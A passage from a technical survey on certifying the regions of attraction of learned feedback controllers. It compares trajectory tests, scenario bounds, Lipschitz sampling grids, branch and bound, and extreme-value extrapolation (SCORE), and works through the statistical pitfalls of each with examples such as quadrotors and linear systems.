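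Li and colleagues estimated the volume of the 12-variable region from a dense sample of the full domain, so some uniform draws must have landed in the region. Those points would have been suitable starting states for the trajectory test. During training, however, Li and colleagues find states in the region with the gradient steps described earlier. In the 12-dimensional ball example, more than 99.9% of uniform points begin outside the ball, so these steps would leave nearly all of them at or near its surface. If the test used points found this way, the 0.0003% bound would apply to that distribution of starting states and not to the region's volume.

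Starting runs at the edge of the region rather than throughout it may not matter much, because most of the volume in twelve dimensions is near the edge, and if a run from the edge converges, so do runs from every state it passes through. But gradient steps could still move many points to the same few parts of the edge and leave others untested.

Random walks are the usual alternative when rejection sampling takes too long, but their successive states are correlated. Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026) warn in *SCORE* that samples from such a walk give no unconditional guarantee without a bound on how quickly the walk approaches its target distribution.

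### Violations and failing starts

A sample can also test the decrease condition itself. It is tempting to treat a small share of violations as a small share of failing starts, but the two shares can be completely different. Kenanian, Balkan and colleagues (2018), in *Data Driven Stability Analysis of Black-box Switched Linear Systems*, illustrate this with the system

x1(t+1) = 0.14·x1(t), x2(t+1) = 1.35·x2(t).

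x1 decays and x2 grows, so every trajectory diverges unless it starts with x2 = 0. The candidate Lyapunov function V = x1² + x2² does not decrease wherever |x2| is at least about 1.09 times |x1|. This region covers 47% of any disc centered at the origin.

Kenanian and colleagues point out that we can make the share of the disc where V fails to decrease as small as we like by moving the growth factor closer to 1. With 1.0001 in place of 1.35, that share is only 0.9%. A sample of 100 random states would then have a 40% chance of containing no violation, yet trajectories from practically every starting state still fail. Because x1 shrinks so quickly, trajectories from the rest of the disc enter the narrow cone where V rises and never leave it.

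The 12-variable quadrotor may be an example of the opposite. A gradient search often finds violations there, although all the simulated trajectories converge. A bound on the share of states with violations therefore can't replace a bound on the share of starting states whose trajectories don't converge.

Sampled trajectories can support stronger conclusions about stability for switched linear systems, which apply one of several matrices at each step. Kenanian and colleagues assume that the user observes the states but not the matrices. Scaling a starting state scales its whole trajectory by the same factor, so starting states on the unit sphere represent all others. From finite trajectories, Kenanian and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the worst-case growth rate at a confidence level the user chooses. If the bound is below 1, the system is stable at that confidence level. This argument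 doesn't apply to a drone, because doubling its initial tilt doesn't double its whole trajectory.

### Deciding whether a run has converged

Simulations are finite, so the usual test counts a run as converged if its final state is within some tolerance of the target. Runs that are too short can make this test stricter than necessary, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, but false successes are more dangerous. In the system above with the factor 1.0001, a trajectory from (0.5, 0.001) eventually diverges, but after 1,000 steps it is only 0.0011 from the origin, so a tolerance of 0.01 would count it as converged.

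A local certificate removes this problem. If all trajectories from some neighbourhood of the target provably converge, a simulated run only has to reach that neighbourhood to establish convergence. The quadratic certificates that close the hole around the equilibrium can also serve this purpose.

Cunis (2023), in *Probabilistic Region-of-Attraction Estimation with Scenario Optimization and Converse Theorems*, turns this idea into a simple rule for discrete-time systems. First find a radius r such that every trajectory starting within r of the target converges. Then simulate p steps and add up the squared distances of the p + 1 states from the target. If

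|x(0)|² + |x(1)|² + … + |x(p)|² < (p + 1)r²,

at least one of these states is within r of the target, so the trajectory converges. For a linear system with a limited input, Cunis uses r = 1.5052 and p = 25, which gives a threshold of about 58.9. A trajectory that fails the rule may still converge, so the rule errs on the safe side.

Integration error can also produce false results. The state of an undamped spring, x1' = x2 and x2' = −x1, circles the origin forever. With a step of 0.1, the backward Euler method, a common way of simulating stiff systems, divides the state's distance from the origin by √1.01 at every step. Starting from a distance of 1, the simulated state is within 10⁻¹⁰ of the origin after 5,000 steps, so the test would report convergence. The forward Euler method multiplies the distance by the same factor and would report divergence. Repeating the runs with a smaller step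 exposes both errors.

Schultz and colleagues tested the effect of rounding by keeping only a chosen number of significant digits in every calculation. They first studied a driven pendulum whose basins have fractal boundaries. Magnifying such a boundary reveals ever more interleaved pieces of different basins. A numerical error of size ε makes the outcome uncertain for a share of starting points proportional to ε^α, where α is 1 for a smooth boundary and can be much smaller for a fractal one. If α = 0.5, making the error 100 times smaller makes the uncertain share only 10 times smaller.

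Changing the precision changed the outcome for some of the pendulum's starts, but hardly changed the estimated share of each basin. With 1,000 starts, most estimates were within one standard error of the most precise one. This is reassuring for estimates of large shares, but the standard error at that sample size is up to 1.6 percentage points. The experiment could not have detected an error rate of one label in 100,000, which would matter for a bound of 0.0003%.

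Riddled basins caused much larger errors. In a riddled basin, every neighbourhood of every point contains a set of positive area that belongs to another basin. For a map of the plane with three riddled basins, changing the precision changed the estimated shares by up to 50%, with no consistent trend. In a smaller window away from the attractors, the shares varied by up to about 20%. Close to one of the attractors, where its basin fills nearly all the space, most of the variation stayed within one standard error.

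Riddling is unlikely to affect a well-designed controller. If the target is asymptotically stable and the closed loop is continuous, every converging trajectory eventually enters a small ball around the target from which all trajectories converge. Trajectories that start close enough to its initial state enter the ball too. Every state in the region of attraction therefore has a neighbourhood that converges, which no state in a riddled basin has. For a continuous closed loop, a local certificate of asymptotic stability is enough to rule out riddling.

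Fractal boundaries are still possible, especially if the proposed set reaches the edge of the true region. Schultz and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate at lower precision and comparing the change in the estimate with the standard error. When a test has no failures, it is more informative to rerun the same starting points and count how many labels change.

### Choosing the level from the samples

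A test usually produces some failures at first, and the natural response is to lower the level until the set excludes them. For a single level and a fixed V, a slightly different form of the zero-failure bound still holds for the smaller set, even though the same samples determined that set.

Simulation can be used to shrink the original set by testing N independent random starting states from it, lowering the level to the smallest V among those that fail, and keeping only states strictly below that level. If c* is the lowest level at which the failing states with V ≤ c* make up a share ε of the original set, the chosen level can be above c* only if none of the N samples hit one of those failing states. This has probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is about 5% when ε = 3/N. At 95% confidence, the failing states left in the smaller set therefore make up at most about 3/N of the original set.

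*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (Malik, Tariq and Akhtar, 2026) proves this for states that violate a decrease condition, but the argument also works for failing initial states. The argument is the one-parameter case of scenario optimisation, which chooses a design from random samples and bounds the probability that a new sample will violate the design's requirements.

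The bound applies to the failing share of the original set, and in high dimensions the failing share of a smaller set can be much larger. If V is quadratic in twelve variables, halving the level leaves 1/64 of the volume, so failures that make up 0.0003% of the original set could make up 0.019% of the smaller one. Drawing new starting states from the smaller set avoids this problem.

Reporting the 3/N bound is misleading when a team tests several controllers and picks one that passed. Suppose a team trains 20 controllers, each with a failing share of exactly 3/N, and tests each one on its own N starts. Each has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The team can either retest the chosen controller on new samples or divide δ by 20 before testing, which doubles the bound to about 6/N. States used to train V or the controller can't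 serve as test samples, because training has already removed many of the failures among them.

Cunis follows these rules by using separate samples for the shape and the level. The first batch determines a polynomial that approximates the sum of squared distances. The second contains only states that fail the finite rule above, and the level is the lowest value of the polynomial among them. If this batch has

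N₂ ≥ 1.58·ln(1/δ)/ε

states, then with confidence 1 − δ the estimate includes at most a share ε of the states that fail the rule. Neither the degree of the polynomial nor the number of state variables affects N₂. Fitting the shape accurately does take more samples when the polynomial has more coefficients.

For the linear system with a limited input, 2,000 samples give a bound of 1.09% at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶. The direct argument above, (1 − ε)^N = δ, gives 0.69%, so the factor of 1.58 makes the formula somewhat cautious. Of 10,000 test points, an average of 0.04% were inside the estimate but failed the rule, with 0.13% in the worst repetition. These percentages are of all test points and would be somewhat higher as shares of the failing points alone.

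Cunis's second example used a predictive controller that stops its optimisation early. When the polynomial's degree was raised from 2 to 8 with the sample sizes fixed, the average share of test points that the estimate wrongly left out fell from 11.85% to 1.60%. The share wrongly included stayed at 0.04% or less, so the higher degree gave a larger estimate without weakening the guarantee.

The ε in this guarantee is a share of the states outside the region, so the guarantee is weak when the region fills little of its box. The cartpole's region fills about 0.6% of its box. Wrongly including 1.09% of the states outside the region would add a set 1.7 times as large as the region. For such small regions, it is better to draw the starting states from inside the proposed set, so that the bound is a share of that set.

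### A verified inner layer and a sampled outer layer

Malik and colleagues combine several of these ideas for controllers that make a vehicle follow a path. Their controllers cancel the nonlinear terms in the equations of motion, so the tracking error behaves like a stable linear system. This requires dividing by the speed of a unicycle or the thrust of a quadrotor, so the controller is undefined where these are zero. They prove that every trajectory that stays within the permitted states and away from these singularities converges to the path, so a starting state can fail to converge only if its trajectory reaches a limit on the permitted states or a singularity.

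Their estimate has two layers:

- The inner layer is a sublevel set of a known quadratic function of the tracking error. Branch and bound with interval arithmetic checks that trajectories can't leave it. They describe this layer as "verified, not proved", because the check relies on the accuracy of a mathematical software library and a 1% safety margin in the level.
- The outer layer is a sublevel set of a learned function. For each sampled state, they check whether the function is lower after 1, 2, 4 or 8 units of rescaled time. No proof covers the states between the samples.

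With the network fixed, they draw a million uniform samples from the box and lower the outer level to exclude every violation they find. By the scenario argument, the remaining violations occupy at most ln(10⁶)/10⁶, or 0.0014%, of the box at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶. Citing the example of Kenanian and colleagues, they don't treat this as a limit on how many starting points fail, so they draw another million samples and simulate trajectories from those inside the estimate. A run ends when its trajectory reaches the inner layer, and every run that reached it did so within 8 units of rescaled time, although the limit was 200.

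The trajectory test for each case used the union of the estimates from four networks trained for that case. The coverage figures in the table give the share of a region of attraction, found by simulation, that an estimate covers, averaged over the networks. The last column is calculated from the reported counts with the Clopper-Pearson formula, at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶.

| Case | State variables | Coverage, inner layer | Coverage, both layers | Starts inside the union | Failures | Largest failing share of the union |
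|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, circle | 4 | 6.4% | 72.0% | 641,790 | 1 | 0.0026% |
| Unicycle, sine curve | 4 | 1.1% | 83.4% | 815,296 | 1 | 0.0020% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 0.0% | 19.1% | 135,702 | 1 | 0.012% |

The sampled layer accounts for nearly all the coverage. For comparison, two neural methods that solve Zubov's equation covered at most 11.3%, 4.0% and 0.0% of the same regions on average, even though they learned from simulated trajectories.

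Malik and colleagues state their bound as a share of the box, 0.0017% in each case. For the quadrotor, the union fills only 14% of the box, so the bound is about 0.012% of the union. In six dimensions, a failing set of that size could be 22% as wide as the union if it had the same shape.

Each of the three failing trajectories still leaves the box when simulated with steps a sixteenth as long, so the failures are real. None of the three unions therefore lies entirely within the true region of attraction, although the earlier test had removed every violation it found. A separate set of 50,000 reference states contained no failing start inside any estimate. Those states also came from a quasi-random sequence, which spreads points evenly instead of drawing them independently, so the zero-failure bound doesn't strictly apply to them.

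To check the labels, Malik and colleagues classified 9,000 reference states with both the trajectory test and their reference simulation, and the two disagreed on 41. A reference simulation with a finer step agreed with the trajectory test on 38 of these. In the other three, the trajectory test had wrongly reported a failure, which is the safe kind of error. But none of the 41 states was inside an estimate, so the comparison provides little evidence about the labels that the bound depends on. The test could also miss a trajectory that crosses a narrow forbidden zone between two time steps, although it does detect a change of sign in the unicycle's speed or the quadrotor's thrust.

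Lowering the level after every violation also makes the size of the estimate depend on which samples are drawn. For the quadrotor, changing only the random samples in the final test changed a network's coverage by up to 7 percentage points. At the lowered levels, even the exact value function would have covered only 46.8% of the region. Verifying the outer layer instead of testing it with samples would require a guaranteed enclosure of all trajectories from each small cell over at least one unit of time. Malik and colleagues leave this to future work.

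## Bounding the worst violation from samples

Whether V decreases throughout a band depends on one number, the largest value of dV/dt there:

γ* = max dV/dt over all states with c1 ≤ V(x) ≤ c2.

If γ* is negative, the decrease condition holds in the whole band. If it is zero or positive, the state where the maximum occurs is a counterexample. In the earlier check of x' = −x + x³ with V = x² on the band 0.04 ≤ V ≤ 0.81, γ* is −0.0768.

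*Learning Region of Attraction for Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2021) computes the discrete-time version of this maximum exactly. It replaces the dynamics with a ReLU network plus a known error bound, then uses a mixed-integer solver to find the largest change in V outside a small box around the target. The solver's running time grows exponentially in the worst case, so researchers use samples for larger systems.

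The value of dV/dt at any state in the band is a lower bound on γ*. An upper bound requires an assumption about either how quickly dV/dt can change between samples or how its largest values are distributed.

### Gradient search

A gradient search looks for the highest lower bound it can find. Li and colleagues maximise

L(x) = min(dV/dt, V(x) − c1, c2 − V(x)),

which is positive only if x is inside the band and V rises there. The search starts from many random states and takes repeated steps uphill.

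The result of a search depends on where it starts. For x' = −x + x³ with V = x², c1 = 0.04 and c2 = 1.1, the band includes real violations at |x| > 1. A search that starts above x = 0.707 moves outwards and finds a violation at about x = 1.016, where it stops with L at 0.067. A search that starts below 0.707 moves inwards, because dV/dt also rises towards zero at the equilibrium. It stops just inside the hole, at V of about 0.013, where L is −0.027. About 60% of uniform starts in the band end there and find no violation.

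Restarts help, but less in high dimensions. Suppose the states from which the search succeeds form a set a tenth as wide as the region in each dimension. In two dimensions, about 100 of 10,000 random starts would land in that set, but in six dimensions the chance that even one does is about 1%.

If N independent restarts all find no violation, the zero-failure bound implies that the search would find one from at most about 3/N of the starting states. The bound does not limit how large dV/dt might be at a violation the search missed.

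### What each training stage achieves

Li and colleagues trained controllers with each stage of their method alone (fitting Zubov's equation and training on counterexamples) and with both together. They checked these controllers with trajectory tests, gradient search and formal verification. The results were the same for the cartpole and the planar quadrotor, except that the full method has no formal result for the quadrotor's band.

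| Training | Trajectory test | Gradient search | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Counterexample stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages, random training states | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages, full method | 100% | 100% | 100% (cartpole only) |

The first stage therefore produces the working controller, and the second makes V usable as a certificate. The form of Zubov's equation suggests why the first stage isn't enough for that. It trains V towards

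dV/dt = −a(1 − V²)|x|^p,

where a and p are positive constants. The right side is close to zero near the equilibrium, where |x| is small, and also near the outer edge, where V is close to 1. At the cartpole's outer level of 0.95, the factor 1 − V² is about 0.1. A modest fitting error can turn dV/dt positive near either edge even if V is accurate on average.

The counterexample stage, which removes these violations, takes 3% to 16% of the total training time on the two-variable systems, 42% on the cartpole and 68% on the planar quadrotor.

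Counterexample training stops once its search has found no violations for a set number of steps. Passing a final test with the same search is then weak evidence that none remain, because training has already removed the violations that this search finds easily. For the 12-variable quadrotor, Li and colleagues could often still find violations after prolonged counterexample training by running longer searches with more restarts.

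*Neural-NPV Control* uses a looser standard, under which a controller passes if the share of search samples that violate the condition stays below a small number such as 1%. The paper relies on gradient search and simulation because its V depends on a changing parameter as well as the state, which existing verifiers don't directly support. But one real violation is enough to refute the decrease condition, and the share depends on how long the search runs. The paper's trajectory test is stricter than usual because it requires both that the state converge and that V fall steadily along each run.

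### How trajectories converge while V rises

The decrease condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, so all the simulated trajectories of the 12-variable quadrotor can converge even though V rises at some states. A linear system shows how:

x1' = −x1 + 4x2, x2' = −x2.

Here x2 decays to zero and x1 follows, so every trajectory converges. For V = x1² + x2², however,

dV/dt = −2x1² + 8x1x2 − 2x2²,

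which is positive wherever x2/x1 lies between 0.27 and 3.73. These states make up a third of every disc around the origin, so a gradient search would find violations immediately. From (1, 1), V rises from 2 to about 3.8 before it falls. After 2.2 units of time, every trajectory is closer to the origin than it was at the start.

Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada (2026), in *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions*, build a stability theory on this kind of delayed decrease. They allow trajectories that start in a sublevel set to leave it, as long as they return within a fixed time. They prove that if a system is exponentially stable, any norm, such as the distance from the origin, satisfies a version of their conditions that ignores a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. So V can rise at many states even if the controller has no fault.

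For the 12-variable quadrotor, though, a faulty V is only one possible explanation. A few trajectories may really fail, and a million random starts could have missed them. A simple check is to simulate from the counterexamples. V is faulty at a counterexample if the trajectory from it converges, but if the trajectory settles elsewhere, the claimed region is wrong.

Bobiti and Lazar (2016) ran this test on a two-variable system in *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems*. Most trajectories from states that failed the test converged to other equilibria. Those states mostly marked the actual boundary of the region of attraction.

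### The spacing that a proof requires

Samples can prove the decrease condition if dV/dt has a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much it changes per unit of distance. If every state is within τ of a sample and dV/dt is below −Lτ at every sample, the condition holds at every state.

The required spacing follows from the margin. Suppose dV/dt is at most −m throughout the band. Every sample in the band is then certain to pass if Lτ < m, so τ must be below m/L. If we divide the space into cubes of width h and sample the centre of each one, the farthest states are at the corners, at a distance of h√n/2 in n dimensions. The spacing must therefore satisfy

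h < 2m/(L√n).

The table gives the number of samples needed to cover the box from −1 to 1 in every variable.

| State variables | Samples at a spacing of 0.1 | Largest distance to a sample | Samples needed to bring that distance down to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 0.071 | 841 |
| 6 | 64 million | 0.122 | 14 billion |
| 12 | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.173 | 1.4 × 10²² |

The boxes for learned controllers can be much larger than this. At a spacing of 0.1, the planar quadrotor's box would take 4.2 × 10¹⁵ samples. Sampling only inside the region that Li and colleagues report would still take about 6.6 × 10¹².

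The margin shrinks near the equilibrium, which increases these counts. For x' = −x + x³ with V = x², L is about 2.23 for |x| up to 0.9, and the margin at a small distance r from the origin is about 2r². By symmetry, we only need to check positive x.

| Inner radius of the band | Margin | Largest spacing | Samples up to x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0768 | 0.069 | 11 |
| 0.02 | 0.0008 | 0.00072 | 1,200 |
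| 0.002 | 0.000008 | 0.0000072 | 125,000 |

Shrinking the hole around the equilibrium to a tenth of its width requires a hundred times as many samples along each axis, because the margin shrinks with the square of the distance from the equilibrium while the Lipschitz constant L stays the same. A uniform grid in six dimensions therefore requires 100⁶, or 10¹², times as many samples.

The constant also has to be correct. The slope of dV/dt is at most

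HF + MK,

where H bounds the second derivatives of V, F the speed of the state, M the slope of V, and K the rate of change of f. A controller that reacts sharply makes K large. In the networks of Wei and colleagues, M is known in advance because training rescales or constrains each layer's weights so that no layer can amplify a difference between two inputs.

Limiting the slope of V does not by itself allow a coarser grid, because multiplying V by 0.01 divides both m and L by 100 and leaves the required spacing unchanged. Using fewer samples would require a V whose margin is large relative to its slope and curvature.

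### Using a local constant in each box

A single constant for the whole band is wasteful, because dV/dt changes slowly near the equilibrium, which is where the margin is small. Bobiti and Lazar calculate a separate allowance for each box. They evaluate the function at the centre, and the box passes if the value is below

−(aδ + b),

where δ is the half-width of the box, a is the size of the gradient at the centre, and b bounds the effect of curvature. They obtain b by applying interval arithmetic to the second derivatives over the box. If a box fails, they split it and sample the centre of each part, until the boxes reach a minimum width.

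For x' = −x + x³ on the interval from 0.2 to 0.9, the method needs three samples.

| Interval | dV/dt at the centre | Allowance aδ + b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.9 | −0.422 | 1.250 | Split |
| 0.2 to 0.55 | −0.242 | 0.239 | Proved |
| 0.55 to 0.9 | −0.499 | 0.262 | Proved |

The uniform grid needed 11. Bounding the remainder over each box turns sampling into a form of branch and bound. The resulting proof is as strong as a formal verifier's if the interval calculations are correct.

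Local constants also reduce the number of samples needed when the hole is small. Between r and 2r, the slope of dV/dt is at most about 8r. At 1.5r, dV/dt is about −4.5r², and no state in the interval is more than 0.5r away, so dV/dt can rise by at most about 8r × 0.5r = 4r² and stays negative. One sample therefore covers the whole interval for any r up to 0.2. Seven samples extend the check from 0.2 to below 0.002, where a uniform grid would need more than 100,000.

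In n dimensions, each halving of the distance adds another shell, and each shell needs about the same number of samples. That number still grows exponentially with n. Siegelmann and colleagues prove a similar result for their trajectory-based test. To certify convergence from a ball of radius R to a neighbourhood of radius ε, it needs on the order of

Mⁿ·log(R/ε)

short simulations. Here M is not the slope of V but a constant that grows as the decay rate the user wants to certify approaches the true one. The logarithm makes a small hole affordable, while Mⁿ keeps high dimensions expensive.

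Bobiti and Lazar's two-variable example took 2,012 samples, compared with 3,191 for their earlier version, which used only square boxes. In this example they require V to be lower after four steps, rather than after every step, and then add up V over four consecutive states to get an ordinary Lyapunov function. The same method would work for the linear system above with V = x1² + x2², if V were compared over 2.2 or more units of time.

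Near the equilibrium, the example relies on a quadratic function, which is tested with fmincon, a local optimiser in MATLAB. Because fmincon is another gradient search, this part of the example isn't proved. The interval-based local certificates described earlier would supply the missing proof.

### Sampling without the equations

Bobiti and Lazar need the equations of motion, because they differentiate them twice. Hsieh and colleagues need only measured velocities and a Lipschitz constant K for f. Since V is a known formula, the velocity is the only unknown in dV/dt. If the velocity at a sampled state s is y, then at any other state x

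dV/dt ≤ ∇V(x)·y + |∇V(x)|·K·|x − s|.

The first term uses the velocity measured at s, and the second is the most that the change in velocity between s and x can add.

The tool divides the region into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with a sample at each corner. dReal then searches each triangle for a state where none of the corner samples gives a negative bound. If none exists, V decreases throughout the triangle. If dReal finds one, the tool measures the velocity there. The measurement either reveals a real violation or adds a corner for a finer division.

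Placing samples only where they are needed can greatly reduce how many are required. For the Van der Pol oscillator, 488 samples were enough, while an earlier method with evenly spaced samples used 9 million. Verifying a path-following controller took 829 samples for a car and 9,825 for a unicycle.

Hsieh and colleagues also tested eight polynomial systems with two or three variables, each on regions of radius 1, 5 and 10 that excluded a ball of radius 0.1 around the equilibrium. The tool succeeded in 18 of the 24 cases, and 14 of those took fewer than 4,000 samples. In the other six, it reached its limit of 500,000 samples or four hours, although dReal, given the equations, confirmed that the final V was valid every time. A larger region can require far more samples. For one two-variable system, increasing the radius from 1 to 5 raised the number of samples from 96 to 116,843, and at radius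 10 the tool reached the sample limit.

The method also requires the user to put the system into any state and measure its velocity there, which may be easy in a simulator but dangerous with a real drone. In addition, K must be a true upper bound. If the user estimates K as the steepest change seen between samples, the estimate is only a lower bound, which is the same weakness a gradient search has. Steeper changes could occur between the samples, and the proof would then fail without any visible sign.

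### Extrapolating to the largest value

SCORE, the method of Zanotta and colleagues, needs no Lipschitz constant. It estimates γ* from the pattern of the largest sampled values, much as hydrologists estimate the worst possible flood from a record of yearly maxima. It works as follows:

1. Start many random walks, or chains, at uniformly distributed states in the band. Each step moves uphill in dV/dt and adds random noise. A state that leaves the band is moved back to it.
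2. Record dV/dt at the end of each chain, divide the chains into blocks, and keep only the largest value in each block.
3. Fit these block maxima to a generalised extreme value distribution, the standard model for maxima of large samples. It has a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ.
4. If ξ is negative, the distribution has a finite upper limit at μ − σ/ξ, which serves as the estimate of γ*. If ξ is zero or positive, the test fails.
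5. Repeat the fit on random resamples of the block maxima (the bootstrap), and take a high percentile of the resulting limits as an upper bound on γ*.

SCORE accepts the band if this bound is negative and a goodness-of-fit test does not reject the fitted distribution. It assumes a separate local certificate covers the hole. To find the largest acceptable region, it repeats both checks, bisecting on the outer level.

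Zanotta and colleagues first tried SCORE on the Van der Pol oscillator at 99% confidence. Sum-of-squares optimisation certified 95% of the true region, while SCORE certified 83% with the same V. The 12-percentage-point gap comes from SCORE being more conservative, since nothing else changed. With a V from their own simpler training method, SCORE certified only 37%, so the choice of V mattered more than the method of checking it.

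The bisection weakens the stated confidence, just as testing several controllers does. With ten tests at 99% confidence each, the chance of accepting an invalid level could be as high as 10%.

The second experiment used linear systems x' = Mx, where M is a dense matrix, and a ten-minute limit per task. SCORE accepted a system with 500 variables at a nominal confidence of 99.99%. Sum-of-squares optimisation reached 20 variables, and the combinations of neural networks and SMT solvers reached between 2 and 10. However, these other methods are meant to produce proofs, and SCORE's result depends on its statistical assumptions.

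SCORE could not rescue the certificate for the 12-variable quadrotor. Gradient search has already found states there where V rises, so γ* is positive.

### When the chains miss the peak

The most important assumption is that the chains mix, meaning they run long enough to visit every part of the band in the right proportions. Zanotta and colleagues note that if the samples' distribution is within δ of the ideal in total variation distance, any stated probability weakens by at most δ. But nobody knows δ for a typical learned V.

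The captured-wedge example shows how mixing can fail. In its six-dimensional version, the pocket fills only 10⁻¹² of the unit ball, so a million random chains would almost certainly all start outside it. Outside the pocket, dV/dt is −2V, so the uphill steps lead towards the hole. The block maxima would then come from the edge of the hole and could fit the model well. SCORE would probably estimate a negative limit and accept a region that contains a trap.

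Random noise can in principle carry a chain from one peak to another. The time this takes grows roughly as e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the depth of the dip between the peaks and T is the noise level. This factor is about 500 million when Δ = 1 and T = 0.05. More noise makes crossings easier but leaves fewer chains near the top of a peak, where the fit needs data. The goodness-of-fit test doesn't reveal missed peaks, because it compares the model only with values the chains reached.

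### The shape of the maximum

Zanotta and colleagues also assume that the maximum occurs at a single state, or at finitely many, and that dV/dt falls away from it like the p-th power of the distance. For an ordinary smooth peak, p = 2. The shape parameter then follows from a volume calculation. States where dV/dt is within z of the maximum lie within a distance proportional to z^(1/p), so in n dimensions they fill a volume proportional to z^(n/p). Extreme value theory translates this exponent into

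ξ = −p/n.

As n grows, ξ approaches zero and the upper limit moves far beyond the data. The last column of the table gives the value that one block maximum in a thousand exceeds.

| State variables | Shape for p = 2 | Upper limit, in scale units above the location | One maximum in 1,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 6 | −0.333 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 12 | −0.167 | 6 | 4.1 |
| 500 | −0.004 | 250 | 6.8 |

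With 500 variables, the data reach about 7 scale units above the location, but the fitted curve has to be extended to 250 units to reach the limit. A small error in ξ therefore changes the estimated limit substantially. If the fit gives −0.003 instead of −0.004, the limit rises from 250 to 333 units, and at −0.005 it drops to 200.

Such errors are unavoidable at realistic sample sizes. With 1,000 block maxima, the standard error of ξ near zero is about 0.02, five times the true value. The fitted ξ would be zero or positive about 43% of the time, and SCORE would then reject the band. An underestimate is more dangerous, because a fitted value of −0.04 puts the limit only 25 units above the location, a tenth of the correct distance.

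With the theoretical shape, SCORE can accept a 500-variable system only if σ is less than 1/250 of the distance from μ to zero. Zanotta and colleagues don't report the fitted parameters, so readers can't tell whether σ was that small or whether the fitted shape was further from zero than the theory predicts.

Very low dimensions cause a different difficulty. SCORE fits the model by maximum likelihood, and the standard theory for that method covers shapes above −0.5, but a smooth peak in two dimensions has a shape of −1. The model is easiest to fit in intermediate dimensions, such as 6 or 12.

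### A maximum on the inner boundary

The assumption about the peak fails in a very common case. Since dV/dt rises to zero at the equilibrium, a good V often has its largest value in the band on the inner boundary, V = c1. Let s be the distance from that boundary and t the displacement along it. Near an isolated maximum, dV/dt typically falls by about

as + b|t|²,

where a and b are positive constants. The fall is linear away from the boundary but quadratic along it. Zanotta and colleagues' theorem requires a single power p in all permitted directions, so it doesn't cover this case.

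The volume calculation still works when the maximum is on the boundary. States whose value is within z of the maximum extend a distance proportional to z away from the boundary and proportional to √z in each of the n − 1 directions along it. Their volume is therefore proportional to z^((n+1)/2), which gives a shape parameter of ξ = −2/(n + 1). This is still negative, so the theorem could probably be extended. In two dimensions, ξ would be −2/3, compared with −1 for a smooth interior peak.

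The maximum may also not be isolated. For x' = −x with V = |x|², dV/dt has the same value on the entire inner boundary. The share of states where dV/dt is within z of its maximum is then proportional to z, so ξ is −1 in every dimension. For 500 variables, the formula −p/n would place the upper limit 250 scale units above the location when the correct distance is one, an error on the safe side in this example.

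### Linear systems have an exact answer

The 500-variable experiment doesn't need statistics at all. For x' = Mx and a quadratic V = xᵀPx,

dV/dt = xᵀ(PM + MᵀP)x.

This is negative for every x other than 0 exactly when the largest eigenvalue of PM + MᵀP is negative. An ordinary computer can compute the eigenvalues of a 500-by-500 matrix in about a second or less, and the result holds over the entire space, including the hole.

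In the two-variable linear system above, V = x1² + x2² corresponds to P = I. The matrix PM + MᵀP has eigenvalues 2 and −6, so V fails. Solving the Lyapunov equation PM + MᵀP = −I gives a better function,

V = 0.5x1² + 2x1x2 + 4.5x2²,

with dV/dt = −x1² − x2². One solution of the same equation decides whether a 500-variable system is stable.

The experiment shows that the chains and the fit are computationally feasible in 500 dimensions, but a linear system with a quadratic V avoids the hardest part of the problem. When V decreases along trajectories, the largest dV/dt in the band is on the inner boundary, because dV/dt scales with the square of the distance from the origin. Every local maximum on that boundary is also a global one, so the chains cannot get stuck at a lower one.

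The exact γ* is known for these systems, so they could be used to check SCORE's stated confidence. A user could run the method repeatedly and count how often its upper bound falls below the true value. If the stated confidence is 99%, 299 runs without such an error would support it, and at ten minutes each they would take about two days. Testing the mixing assumption would require a nonlinear example with a small region of known violations, placed away from the states where the chains naturally end.
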